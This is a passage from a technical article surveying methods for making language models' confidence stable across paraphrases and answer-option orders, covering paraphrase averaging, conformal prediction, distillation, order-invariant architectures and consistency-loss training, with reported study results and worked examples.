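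This would be easy to change. A training program could pick a paraphrase, a template and an elicitation prompt at random for each example and leave the scoring rule as it is. ConfTuner needs only 2,000 questions and about four minutes on four GPUs, so training on even ten wordings of every question would take little compute. Word scales would need an extra step, because the program would have to assign a probability to a phrase such as "fairly certain" before scoring it.

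A fair test would train three models on the same number of examples: one with a single wording per question, one with several wordings, and one with several wordings and a consistency term. It would then elicit each model's confidence in a fixed set of answers, using prompts that none of the models had seen, and report how much the confidence in each answer varied across prompts, along with the Brier score and AUROC. If the second model matched the third, a correctness reward on varied prompts would be enough without the consistency term.

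## Treating disagreement across wordings as uncertainty

A consistency loss and a reward for correct confidence both aim to remove differences between wordings, but those differences may be worth measuring first. The correct answer depends on what a question means, so a model that knows the answer should give it for any sensible phrasing. If the model is guessing, an incidental word can change its answer. When an answer changes with the phrasing, the model therefore probably doesn't know it.

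People who doubt a model's answer already ask again in other words and take a different answer as a sign of uncertainty. A model trained only to answer consistently could repeat the same wrong guess for every wording, so the training would make this check useless without adding any knowledge.

### From five paraphrases to one confidence

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Write several paraphrases of the question, by hand, with a language model, or by translating the question into another language and back.
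2. Give each paraphrase to the model separately, and record its answer and, where possible, its confidence.
3. Group the answers that have the same meaning. Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
4. Count how many answers fall in each group, or average the confidence in each answer.

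The table shows how an imaginary model might answer five paraphrases of "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?", this time without a list of options.

| Paraphrase | Answer | Confidence in Astana | Confidence in Almaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city is Kazakhstan's capital? | Astana | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Name the capital city of Kazakhstan. | Astana | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Where is Kazakhstan's seat of government? | Almaty | 0.30 | 0.60 |
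| Kazakhstan's capital is which city? | Astana | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| What city serves as the capital of Kazakhstan? | Nur-Sultan | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.25 |

Nur-Sultan was Astana's official name from 2019 to 2022, so four of the five answers name the same city. Counting gives Astana a confidence of 4/5 = 0.8. Comparing only the spelling would match three answers and give 0.6. Averaging gives 0.64 because it also includes the model's confidence under each wording.

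Pedapati and colleagues use the number of groups, which is two here, as one of several inputs to a small statistical model that predicts whether the answer is correct. That number alone can't distinguish a four-to-one split from a three-to-two split.

The same figures show how much of the model's uncertainty comes from wording. If $p_k$ is the confidence in Astana under wording $k$ and $\bar p$ is the average over $K$ wordings, then

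$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(1-p_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2.$$

The left side is the variance of an answer (counted as 1 for Astana and 0 for anything else) to a randomly chosen paraphrase. The first term on the right is the uncertainty within each wording, and the second is the variation between wordings. In the example, the equation becomes 0.230 = 0.184 + 0.046, so differences in wording account for about a fifth of the uncertainty.

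### Whether disagreement predicts mistakes

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a new paraphrase reveals more than another sample from the same prompt. They asked GPT-3.5 to answer 1,000 TriviaQA questions and converted its answers into vectors that represent meaning. They measured uncertainty as the total variance of these vectors, which splits into two parts in the same way as the formula above.

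The score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790 when it used six samples from one paraphrase. Using one sample from each of six paraphrases raised this to 0.849, slightly above the 0.835 from twelve samples of one paraphrase. On Natural Questions, the gain at six samples was smaller, from 0.668 to 0.696. AUROC measures only discrimination, although Cox and colleagues call this better calibration.

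Disagreement between paraphrases is informative, but much of the information overlaps with that from ordinary sampling. With four paraphrases and three samples of each, variation between paraphrases had an AUROC of 0.870, variation within paraphrases had 0.869, and the two combined had 0.874. The two are also not fully separate, because with only three samples per paraphrase, some random sampling variation counts as variation between paraphrases.

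The benefit also depends on the model. With twelve samples per question, using six paraphrases instead of one raised AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 for Llama 2 Chat, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base model Meta built it from. Cox and colleagues conclude that the later training made the chat model overly sensitive to phrasing. By their own measure, though, the base model was nearly as sensitive. With two paraphrases, wording accounted for 34% of the base model's variance on TriviaQA and 38% of the chat model's, compared with about 17% expected from a model unaffected by wording. Perhaps the base model gained less because repeated samples from one prompt already captured most of its uncertainty. All these models are old, so the gain may be larger or smaller in current ones.

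### What averaging does to calibration

In 2020, Jiang and colleagues applied the idea to candidate answers instead of questions. They translated each candidate into German and back to produce paraphrases, then added up the probabilities of five versions. For a 3-billion-parameter question-answering model, ECE fell from 0.057 to 0.051 on one collection of multiple-choice questions and from 0.144 to 0.122 on a harder one. It stayed at 0.114 on questions whose answers had to come from a passage. Rescaling the original probabilities with a single fitted number instead lowered ECE more on the two multiple-choice collections, to 0.049 and 0.075.

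*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) reported larger gains. The study expressed each of 7,731 facts through five templates and compared the probabilities a model assigned to the true statement and several false ones. Its average counts a template as zero if it led to a different answer, so Astana in the example would get 0.58 instead of 0.64. For Qwen3.5-9B, calibration error fell from 0.114 with one template to 0.034 with the average. The table gives Brier scores for three of the study's models.

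| Model | One template | Share of templates that agree | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.241 | 0.273 | 0.130 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.130 | 0.110 | 0.076 |

Averaging had a better Brier score than counting for all 25 models in the paper's main comparison. Its advantage over using a single template is less certain. When the templates gave different answers, Kissling and colleagues kept the answer from the template with the lowest confidence. That answer will often be wrong, and the Brier score penalizes low confidence in a wrong answer only slightly. Part of the gain over a single template may therefore come from this choice of answers.

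Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoided this problem by leaving the model's behaviour unchanged. They tested robot policies in simulation, and the robot always followed the original instruction. They used 20 rephrasings only to compute an average confidence before the first movement, then checked whether the robot completed the task.

Averaging reduced the OpenVLA policy's ECE on three sets of tasks, from 0.088 to 0.053, from 0.060 to 0.036 and from 0.151 to 0.116. It also reduced ECE slightly for two of three other policies and raised it from 0.113 to 0.114 for the other. Brier scores changed much less (from 0.150 to 0.145 on OpenVLA's first set of tasks), so averaging did more to correct the general level of confidence than to identify which attempts would fail.

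Zollo and Zemel treat wording as a nuisance and conclude that some of the variation in confidence has nothing to do with the task. Variation can still be a warning, because the spread of confidence across phrasings is evidence about the model's knowledge, even though the effect of any particular phrasing is noise. Averaging confidence across phrasings removes this noise and keeps some of the evidence, because disagreement lowers the average. The averaged confidence also has a better Brier score than a single phrasing does on average, although it can be less well calibrated.

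### Paraphrases that change the question

Disagreement is evidence of ignorance only if the paraphrases mean the same thing. "Where is Kazakhstan's seat of government?" is a safe substitute for a question about its capital, but the substitution fails for the Netherlands, whose capital is Amsterdam and whose government sits in The Hague. A model that answered both questions about the Netherlands correctly would look uncertain because its answers differed.

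Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, provide evidence that rephrasing a question can bias it towards some answers. They had three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters write ten rephrasings of each multiple-choice question and answer every one. They then took the most common answer and used its share of the votes as its confidence. One rephrasing turned a question about where digestion first changes food chemically into a much longer one that mentioned "enzyme secretion", a phrase that favours some options over others.

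Mistral-7B's ECE on a set of difficult science questions fell from 0.258 to 0.120 when the rephrasings only replaced words with synonyms. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the baseline gave every answer 100% confidence. Accuracy also fell from 74.2% to 61.9%, and the Brier score hardly changed.

Against a more informative baseline, the probabilities of the option letters, the best rephrasing method had a higher AUROC in all nine combinations of model and question set but a worse Brier score in seven. Rephrasing also lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points in eight of the nine. Yang and colleagues suspect that some rephrasings destroyed the meaning of the question. Keeping the original answer and using paraphrases only to estimate confidence, as Zollo and Zemel did, would at least protect accuracy.

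Even when the meaning survives, the share of votes depends on how heavily the paraphraser rewrites the question. Yang and colleagues show this with a simplified model of a choice between two answers. Suppose the model favours answer A by log-odds of $z$, and rewording adds random noise that follows a logistic distribution with scale $s$. The chance that a paraphrase still leads to A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/s}}.$$

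If $s = 1$, this equals the probability that the model gives to A, so an answer given a probability of 0.9 would receive 90% of the votes. With heavier rewriting, at $s = 3$, A would receive only 68%, although the model's knowledge is the same. A share of votes therefore needs checking against real accuracy before anyone reads it as a probability.

Automatic checks for changes in meaning can be too lenient. Pedapati and colleagues report that the original prompt implied 99.8% of their paraphrases. But a paraphrase that has lost a detail can still pass this check, because a full description implies a vaguer one. Requiring implication in both directions, as they do when grouping answers, would be stricter.

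### Errors that every wording shares

Averaging may not expose a mistake that the model makes under every wording. If all five paraphrases led to "Almaty", counting would give the wrong answer a confidence of 1. Averaging the model's confidence would give a lower score if that confidence was low each time, which may be why counting did so badly in the knowledge-probing results. But if the model had learned a popular misconception, its average confidence would probably be high too.

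This objection limits the method without refuting it. Disagreement across wordings is a reason to doubt an answer, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the model knows it. As with sample agreement, an answer key makes it possible to replace the confidence of 1 for unanimous answers with their measured accuracy. This corrects the average confidence but doesn't identify which unanimous answers are wrong.

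### Sets of answers with a coverage guarantee

*Conformal prediction* uses an answer key more formally. It returns a set of answers that should contain the correct one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%, rather than one answer with a confidence. It first scores the correct answers to calibration questions and finds a threshold that 90% of them pass. For a new question, it returns every option that passes this threshold. If the threshold were a confidence of 0.2, the first wording in the Kazakhstan table would give only Astana, while the third would give both Astana and Almaty. Averaging across the wordings would give both cities, whichever wording came first.

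The guarantee holds on average over questions if new questions resemble the calibration questions, so it can fail when users phrase theirs differently. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by averaging over six paraphrases. It also replaces the model's own option probabilities with those of a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states and the correct answers.

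The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on five datasets of questions with six options each. Only the test questions were reworded. The last column gives the average number of options that entered or left the set when a question was reworded.

| Source of confidence | Paraphrases averaged | Sets with the correct answer | Average set size | Options changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | none | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
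| Model's probabilities | 6 | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Classifier, original questions | none | 89.6% | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| Classifier, paraphrases added | none | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| Classifier, paraphrases added | 6 | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

The classifier accounts for most of the reduction in set size. Adding paraphrases to its training data barely changed stability, while averaging at answer time reduced the number of changed options by 16%. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled questions, and on a summarization task it chose the correct option 94% of the time, compared with 60% for the language model's probabilities. Its sets therefore reflect what can be predicted from the hidden states, which may differ from the language model's confidence in its answer.

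Averaging the model's own probabilities made the sets less stable. This may be partly because the sets from single wordings were already nearly full, and a set that includes almost every option rarely changes, even when the model's confidence is erratic. On a dialogue task in the paper's main experiment, the single-wording sets contained an average of 5.7 of the six options.

Coverage also fell to 86.1%, below the 90% target. The likely cause is that only the test questions were reworded, since coverage from averaged probabilities was between 89.7% and 91.2% on all five sets when the calibration questions were reworded too. Xin and colleagues prove that the coverage guarantee still holds when only the test questions are reworded, provided that paraphrasing a reworded question produces the same range of phrasings as paraphrasing the original. Real paraphrasers may not meet this condition,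 because a clumsy rewording can lead to more clumsy ones. Rewording the calibration questions as well is a simple precaution.

### Teaching the average to a single wording

The other objection is the cost of extra computation. If a system already samples several times per question, replacing those samples with paraphrases adds little beyond the work of writing them. If it makes only one query per question, using five paraphrases takes roughly five times the computation. Running them in parallel may keep the user from waiting much longer, but it doesn't reduce the cost.

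Distillation would move this extra computation from use to training. A developer would keep a frozen copy of the model, ask it several paraphrases of each training question and average its confidence in each answer. The developer would then train the model on one wording at a time, with the average as the target. In the Kazakhstan example, the targets for every wording would be 0.64 for Astana and 0.25 for Almaty. If the developer were training verbalized confidence, the target for a response of "Almaty" to the third paraphrase would be a stated confidence of 25%.

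A majority label, as in Flip-Flop Consistency, would instead set the target at 1 for Astana and 0 for Almaty, which removes the uncertainty from the target. If training on the average succeeded, a user who rephrased the question would no longer see disagreement, but the model's lower confidence would already reflect the uncertainty.

Swarm distillation is close to this method, but its target changes as the model trains, and its tests measured answers instead of confidence. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* trained stated confidence, but on repeated samples of one wording. Neither study tests a fixed average over paraphrases as a target for confidence.

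Earlier work on a similar problem suggests that one model can learn such an average. Reich, Mueller and Andrews (*Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction*, 2020) trained nine models to label names in text, then trained a single student model on their averaged probabilities. On English text, calibration error was 5.5% for a typical single model, 3.0% for the nine together and 3.3% for the student. On German text, the figures were 8.5%, 4.3% and 5.7%. The student kept about 90% of the improvement in English and two-thirds in German, while needing only as much computation to run as one model.

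Learning an average over wordings could be harder. The student sees one phrasing of a new question and has to predict whether other phrasings would change the answer. It might learn only broad patterns, such as lower confidence on questions about obscure places. A single number also hides the source of the uncertainty, since an average of 0.64 could come from confidence near 0.64 under every wording or from confidence near 1 under some and near 0 under others. Reich and colleagues cite work by Malinin and colleagues that trains a student on the full distribution of an ensemble's predictions, which could preserve this distinction.

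Distillation also copies the errors that all wordings share. If the model is 95% confident in a wrong answer under every paraphrase, training on the average keeps it at 95%. The student in the name-labelling experiment had some protection because a sixth of its training signal came from correct labels and the rest from averaged probabilities. The same mixture would lower the target for the wrong answer from 0.95 to 0.79 and raise the target for Astana from 0.64 to 0.70. Giving the labels more weight would correct shared errors faster, but it would also push the model to memorise the answers to its training questions and become certain of them.

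## Handling the order of answer options

Reordering the answer options is the easiest prompt change to handle, because software can list every version. Two options have 2 orders, four have 4! = 24, and five have 120. Reordering also keeps every word, so it doesn't accidentally change a question's meaning, as a paraphrase can, unless the options refer to one another ("both A and B") or form a scale whose order carries meaning ("low, medium, high"). For other questions, confidence in an answer should be identical under every order, and some methods guarantee that it is.

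### What a preference for a letter does to confidence

Suppose a model has to choose between Astana and Almaty. Its knowledge favours Astana by odds of 3 to 2, a confidence of 0.6. But it also has a bias towards option A, which multiplies the odds of whichever city is listed first by 6.

| Order | Odds for Astana | Confidence in Astana | Confidence in Almaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Astana, (B) Almaty | 3/2 × 6 = 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
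| (A) Almaty, (B) Astana | 3/2 ÷ 6 = 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The model is confident in both orders but gives opposite answers. Each city is in the favoured position once, so the average across the two orders no longer depends on the letter. Averaging the log odds would recover 3 to 2 (a probability of 0.6) exactly, because the factor of 6 cancels. Averaging the probabilities gives a slightly lower 0.55.

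Language models can strongly prefer one answer position over another. In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested models with the correct answer always in the same position. Falcon-7B, normally right about 31% of the time, scored 70.9% when the correct answer was always at A and 3.7% when it was always at B.

A developer can measure the preference once and divide it out, but this removes it fully only if the preference is the same for every question. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, tried this by rescaling the letters' probabilities so that each letter had the same average. They measured how much the options' probabilities changed between two orders, on a scale from 0 to 1 (the change in the example is 0.7). On RACE++, a set of four-option reading-comprehension questions,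 rescaling lowered the average change for Llama-2-7B from 0.67 to 0.58. Fitting the correction separately to each question lowered it to 0.35, so much of the preference depends on the question. But that correction requires running the model on all 24 orders, and a developer who has done that might as well average the results.

### Averaging over orders

Averaging the model's predictions over all 24 orders of four options makes confidence exactly the same whichever order the user supplies. It also raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on RACE++ from 61.2% to 68.3%. It requires running the model 24 times for each question.

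A version that needs less compute uses only the four *cyclic shifts* (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC), which put each option in each position once. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) tested this version on 1,200 multiple-choice questions with two small Qwen3 models.

| Model | Orders averaged | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 0.68 | 49% | 0.182 | 0.69 |
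| Qwen3-0.6B | 4 | 0.58 | 55% | 0.032 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 0.91 | 67% | 0.240 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 0.80 | 71% | 0.084 | 0.80 |

Confidence fell while accuracy rose, which nearly closed the gap between them for the smaller model. Rescaling the probabilities could also have lowered confidence, but it would barely affect AUROC, which rose only slightly.

Averaging over four orders does not give exact stability. Khan and colleagues compared the average over the four shifts with the average over the four shifts of the reversed list. The two averages led to different answers on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger, compared with 42% and 28% for single orders. At least two-thirds of the accuracy gain came from the first extra order, so two runs are worthwhile if four require too much computation.

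### Training with many orders

The simplest training method is to shuffle the options each time a question appears and keep the same correct answer as the target. The option letters then carry no information about which answer is correct, so the ordinary loss penalises a preference for any particular letter.

Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, fine-tuned open models to choose among listed options and report a probability for each. Most of the 261,561 training questions appeared with their options in a new random order on every pass through the data. On seven sets of questions kept out of training, the accuracy of their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 76.8% to 85.0%. Expected calibration error fell from 0.094 to 0.071 on the six sets where they measured it. The training targets also included probabilities from a larger model, so the improvement in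 calibration can't be credited to shuffling alone.

In an earlier version of the set-up, the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model still changed about 6% of its answers when the options were reversed. This figure counts only changed answers, and confidence may have shifted on many more questions where the answer stayed the same.

Stability learned on one kind of task may not transfer to another. Liusie and colleagues found that FlanT5-11B, which its developers had trained on many exam-style questions, was fairly steady on RACE++, with an average change of 0.10. When it judged which of two summaries was more coherent, the change was 0.42.

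#### Distilling the average

Liusie and colleagues also trained a student to reproduce the average over all orders from a single order. Their loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\sigma}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\bar P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \sigma)\big)\Big],$$

where $\bar P$ is the teacher's average over all orders of question $x$, and $P_\theta$ is the student's output when it sees the options in order $\sigma$. In the example, the target would be 0.55 for Astana in both orders. This is the same idea as distilling an average over paraphrases, but with a complete list of wordings to average. It needs no correct answers.

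The students had 110 or 330 million parameters, far fewer than the teachers. In the table, the teacher is Llama-2-7B for RACE++ and FlanT5-11B for judging summaries.

| Model | RACE++ accuracy | RACE++ change between orders | Coherence accuracy | Coherence change between orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, one order | 61.2% | 0.67 | 61.6% | 0.42 |
| Teacher, all orders averaged | 68.3% | 0 | 68.9% | 0 |
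| DeBERTa-base student (110M) | 26.9% | 0.05 | 62.6% | 0.03 |
| DeBERTa-large student (330M) | 47.9% | 0.11 | 65.1% | 0.04 |
| DeBERTa-large student, shown one teacher answer | 68.1% | 0.25 | 66.1% | 0.03 |

On the summaries, distillation achieved much of the gain in accuracy and nearly all of the gain in stability. On RACE++, the smaller student's probabilities were almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

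The students in the last row learned to correct the teacher's answer to a single ordering of the options. They matched the averaged teacher's accuracy on RACE++, but more than a third of the original instability remained, and the large model must still run once for every question. A student the size of the teacher might avoid both problems, though Liusie and colleagues did not test one.

#### Rewarding agreement across orders

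*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning. For each four-option question, the method samples several answers under each of five orders (the four cyclic shifts and the reversed list). It maps each chosen letter back to its option and finds the most common choice across all the samples. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. The score then rises by 1 if the answer matches the most common choice and falls by 1 if it doesn't. The algorithm compares each answer with the samples from all five orders, instead of only those from its own, so an answer the model reaches only under a favorable order is also judged against answers from the other four.

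| Sampled answer | Correctness | Agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and most common | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Correct but less common | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong but most common | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong and less common | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The two middle rows show a weakness in the reward. If 12 of 20 samples say "Almaty" and 8 say "Astana", every answer gets 0, and the model learns nothing from the question except through small rewards for length and format. A reward for correctness alone would have pushed the model toward Astana, the correct answer. With twice the weight on agreement, each "Almaty" answer would get 1 and each "Astana" answer −1. Zheng and colleagues tried the doubled weight on Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy was 0.3 to 1.5 points lower on all seven test sets.

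The researchers tested each multiple-choice question with its options in all 24 orders and measured agreement as the share of orders that led to the most common answer. For Qwen3-8B on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, agreement was 48.2% before training, 63.2% after ordinary GRPO (a reinforcement learning method) and 72.4% after their method at the normal weight. Accuracy was 32.5%, 40.4% and 42.3%, respectively. Most of the improvement came from ordinary GRPO, but the permutation-aware parts of their method added a substantial amount.

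The model's learned consistency was partly specific to the kind of reordering used in training, which changed each option's position and letter together. On PreferenceBench, where the model picks the better of two responses, the trained Llama model gave the same answer to both versions 87.2% of the time under this kind of reordering. Agreement was only 62.8% when only the letters changed, and 66.9% when only the positions changed. These results measure the consistency of the model's answers, not of its confidence.

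### Building the invariance in

A model may still be sensitive to the order of answer options on some questions however it is trained, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. A model whose calculations ignore the order avoids this problem on every question, even on subjects absent from its training. It also needs no loss term that rewards agreement between orders, which could compete with training for correctness or reinforce a mistake that all the orders share. It answers each question in a single run.

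Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, built a model whose output doesn't depend on the order of the answer options. They changed the two things that give a language model information about the order of its input. One is the position number attached to each token. Set-LLM starts every option at the same number, so if the question occupies positions 0 to 5, each option starts at 6. The other is the mask that controls which tokens can influence each other. In Set-LLM, an option's tokens can be influenced by the question and the rest of that option, but not by the other options. Without this restriction, the model couldn't distinguish "cold Astana, warm Almaty" from "warm Astana, cold Almaty", because both pairs have the same words at the same positions.

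Tokens after the options can draw on all of them. At each layer, the model computes a new vector for token $i$ as

$$x_i' = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $v_j$ represents token $j$, and the weight $A_{ij}$ depends on the two tokens and their position numbers. Reordering the options changes none of these quantities, only the order of the terms in the sum, so the result is the same. Egressy and Stühmer prove this for each layer, and it follows for the whole model.

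The Set-LLM experiments used five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on four sets of multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the ordinary Gemma 2B model had an average accuracy of 55.2% but answered only 23.7% of questions correctly under every order of the options. Set-LLM scored 57.8% on both measures, and 65.0% with extra training to adapt it to the new format. Across all 20 combinations of model and question set, Set-LLM with the extra training beat the ordinary model's average accuracy in 18 and a majority vote over many orders in 16.

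The guarantee has practical limits. Because of rounding, a computer can get a different sum when it adds the same terms in a different order, so Egressy and Stühmer had to run the model at 32-bit precision, which takes more compute. A developer also needs access to the model's internals and has to retrain it. Confidence is also harder to measure, and Egressy and Stühmer report only accuracy. The options have no letters, because letters would bring back an order, so confidence would have to come from the probability of each option's text.

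*Set-based prompting*, an earlier method from 2024, makes similar changes to a model without retraining it. The unfamiliar format can lower accuracy, so Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on set-formatted questions from MMLU. Accuracy rose on two other question sets as well, but only with one of the two losses they tried. Cross-entropy on the correct answer made accuracy worse. The successful loss was

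$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; 1 - (p - n)\big),$$

where $p$ is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, and $n$ is that of the most likely wrong one.

Brown and McIlroy say that this leads to "stronger calibration", but they report no measure of calibration, and the form of the loss gives reason to doubt the claim. With two one-token options, the gap $p - n$ is the log-odds of the correct answer. If the model's preferred answer is more likely than not to be correct, the expected loss is lowest at log-odds of 1, a confidence of 0.73. This optimal confidence is the same whether the true chance of being correct is 0.6 or 0.95, so the loss is not a proper scoring rule.

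Removing order also makes a model's output worse when the order matters. Brown and McIlroy split passages from company reports into four groups of sentences and presented the groups as an unordered set. The model's summaries were much worse, and fine-tuning didn't help.

### Sorting the options

Geuter and colleagues get the same guarantee much more simply. They sort the options by their text before adding the letters, so all 24 orders of four options produce the same prompt and therefore the same probabilities. Unlike Set-LLM, this needs no retraining and works with any model, including one that a company offers only through its website.

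| Version of the 4-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | Difference from given order | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options in the given order | 85.4% | | 0.100 |
| Sorted when tested | 86.3% | +1.0 ± 3.5 | 0.103 |
| Sorted in training and when tested | 84.9% | −0.4 ± 2.9 | 0.092 |

The differences are within the noise, although the intervals are too wide to rule out a loss of two or three points. The same study tried an order-invariant encoding, in which the model scored each option in a separate segment. The four versions of this encoding scored 0.6 to 2.4 points below the ordinary letter format, also within the noise. The losses were largest on questions that required comparing the options. Set-LLM may have done better because it lets the tokens after the options attend to all of them at every layer.

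Sorting would scramble a rating scale, so Geuter and colleagues leave its levels in their natural order. Sorting also makes an option's position depend on its wording. If someone rewrites "Astana" as "The city of Astana", it moves from second place to last in the Kazakhstan list, and the answer letters for Bishkek and Tashkent change too.

More important, sorting does not remove the model's preference for a letter. In the two-city example, alphabetical order always puts Almaty at A, so the model would give Almaty 0.8 and Astana 0.2 every time. Its confidence would have a standard deviation of zero across orders but still be badly wrong. If Astana came first alphabetically, the same preference would give it 0.8 and make the model look accurate.

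The average Brier penalty for Astana over the two orders is 0.325, of which 0.1225 is the variance between them. Averaging the two confidences removes that variance, whereas sorting uses only one order and keeps that order's error. Alphabetical order is mostly unrelated to which answer is correct, so over many questions sorted prompts should be about as well calibrated as randomly ordered ones. This is consistent with the nearly unchanged ECE that Geuter and colleagues measured. Set-LLM has an advantage here because the model has no information about an option's position, so position can't affect its answer.

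The table compares the methods for a question with four options.

| Method | Runs per question | Effect of reordering | What the studies measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all orders | 24 | none | accuracy, stability of probabilities |
| Average of four shifts | 4 | reduced | accuracy, answer agreement, ECE, AUROC |
| Training on shuffled options | 1 | reduced | accuracy, answer changes, ECE |
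| Distilled average | 1, of a small student | reduced | accuracy, stability of probabilities |
| Permutation-aware GRPO | 1 | reduced | accuracy, answer agreement |
| Set-LLM | 1, at higher precision | none | accuracy |
| Set-based prompting with fine-tuning | 1 | none | accuracy |
| Sorting | 1 | none | accuracy, ECE |

Only Khan et al. and Geuter et al. report calibration. Their results suggest that a developer who needs only repeatable confidence should sort the options, and one who also wants better-calibrated confidence and can run the model four times per question should average over the shifts. Sorting the options first and then averaging over the four shifts of the sorted list would give both.

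No rule as simple as sorting can standardize paraphrases. Sorting works because it is easy to tell whether two lists contain the same options, and each set of options has exactly one alphabetical order. Nobody can list every paraphrase of a question, and deciding whether two paraphrases mean the same thing can take as much understanding as answering them. A language model could rewrite every question in a standard form, but the result would also depend on the original wording. If "Which city is Kazakhstan's capital?" and "Where is Kazakhstan's seat of government?" led to even slightly different standard questions, the confidence could differ again. Developers can keep the template and the elicitation prompt constant because they write both, but they don't control how users phrase their questions.

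## Whether agreement training makes confidence uninformative

Developers can't standardise how users phrase their prompts, so some stability has to come from training. But a model can minimise a consistency loss by giving the same confidence for every question.

### Why a constant output has no penalty

Let $p(y \mid x, w)$ be the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to question $x$ under wording $w$. A pure consistency loss averages

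$$D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, w)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, w')\big)$$

over questions and pairs of wordings, where $D$ is a measure such as the KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has its minimum of zero when the two distributions are identical. The loss is therefore at its minimum whenever the output depends only on the question's meaning, whether the answers are right or wrong. It is also at its minimum when the output is the same for every question, since it is then the same for every wording too.

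The constant output is probably easier to learn. Suppose the log-odds of "Yes" are 0.8 under one wording and −0.8 under another, or probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. The symmetric KL penalty is 0.30. If training adds 6 to both log-odds, the probabilities become 0.999 and 0.995, and the penalty drops to 0.003. The model has acquired a strong preference for "Yes" without learning that the two wordings mean the same thing. The same shift also lowers the penalty on other questions.

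Sadanandan and Behzadan saw agreement training make confidence uninformative in MedGemma-4B, a medical model that answers questions about images. They trained adapters to give the same yes/no probabilities to two phrasings of a question about a chest X-ray. When they trained with only the consistency loss, the model learned within the first pass through the data to answer "Yes" to every question. Its accuracy fell to chance, while the difference between phrasings was close to zero.

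### Adding the correct answer to the loss

They prevented the collapse by adding a term for accuracy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p') + D_{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)\big] + \lambda\big[-\log p(y) - \log p'(y)\big],$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the yes/no probabilities for a question and its paraphrase, and $y$ is the correct answer. The weight $\lambda$ was 1. In the example, if the correct answer is "No", the shift toward "Yes" saves 0.30 on the first term but raises the second from about 1.5 to 12.

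The adapters were trained on 500 pairs of questions from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays. The table shows results for new questions from that collection and for PadChest, a Spanish collection not used in training.

| Test set | Model | Answers that flip | Average difference in log-odds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, 158 questions | untrained | 14.6% | 1.63 | 84.2% |
| | trained | 4.4% | 0.33 | 82.3% |
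| PadChest, 250 questions | untrained | 13.6% | 1.08 | 66.4% |
| | trained | 7.8% | 0.35 | 69.4% |

The flips are changes in the model's answers, but the log-odds are a measure of confidence based on token probabilities. A log-odds difference of 1.63 centered on 50% corresponds to probabilities of 31% and 69%, while a difference of 0.33 corresponds to 46% and 54%.

Part of that improvement could come from the log-odds shrinking overall. Dividing them all by five would reduce the average difference by 80% without making the model any better at recognising paraphrases. But it would not change any answers, so the drop in flips is better evidence of real progress. A general drift toward "Yes" could also reduce flips, but the answer to half of the MIMIC-CXR questions is "No", so accuracy would have fallen much further than it did.

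Confidence may have flattened somewhat on PadChest. For small movements, the share of answers that flip is roughly proportional to the average movement and to how many questions lie near even odds. Movement fell by 68% but flips fell by only 43%, so more questions probably ended up near even odds. The samples are small, and the study doesn't report ECE, Brier scores or AUROC, which would have helped settle this.

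The paper also lacks a run with only the accuracy term, which already trains the model to give the same correct answer to both phrasings. The researchers say that a higher $\lambda$ made the model less consistent, which suggests that the consistency term contributed something. A lower $\lambda$ risked partial collapse.

### Safeguards that need no answer key

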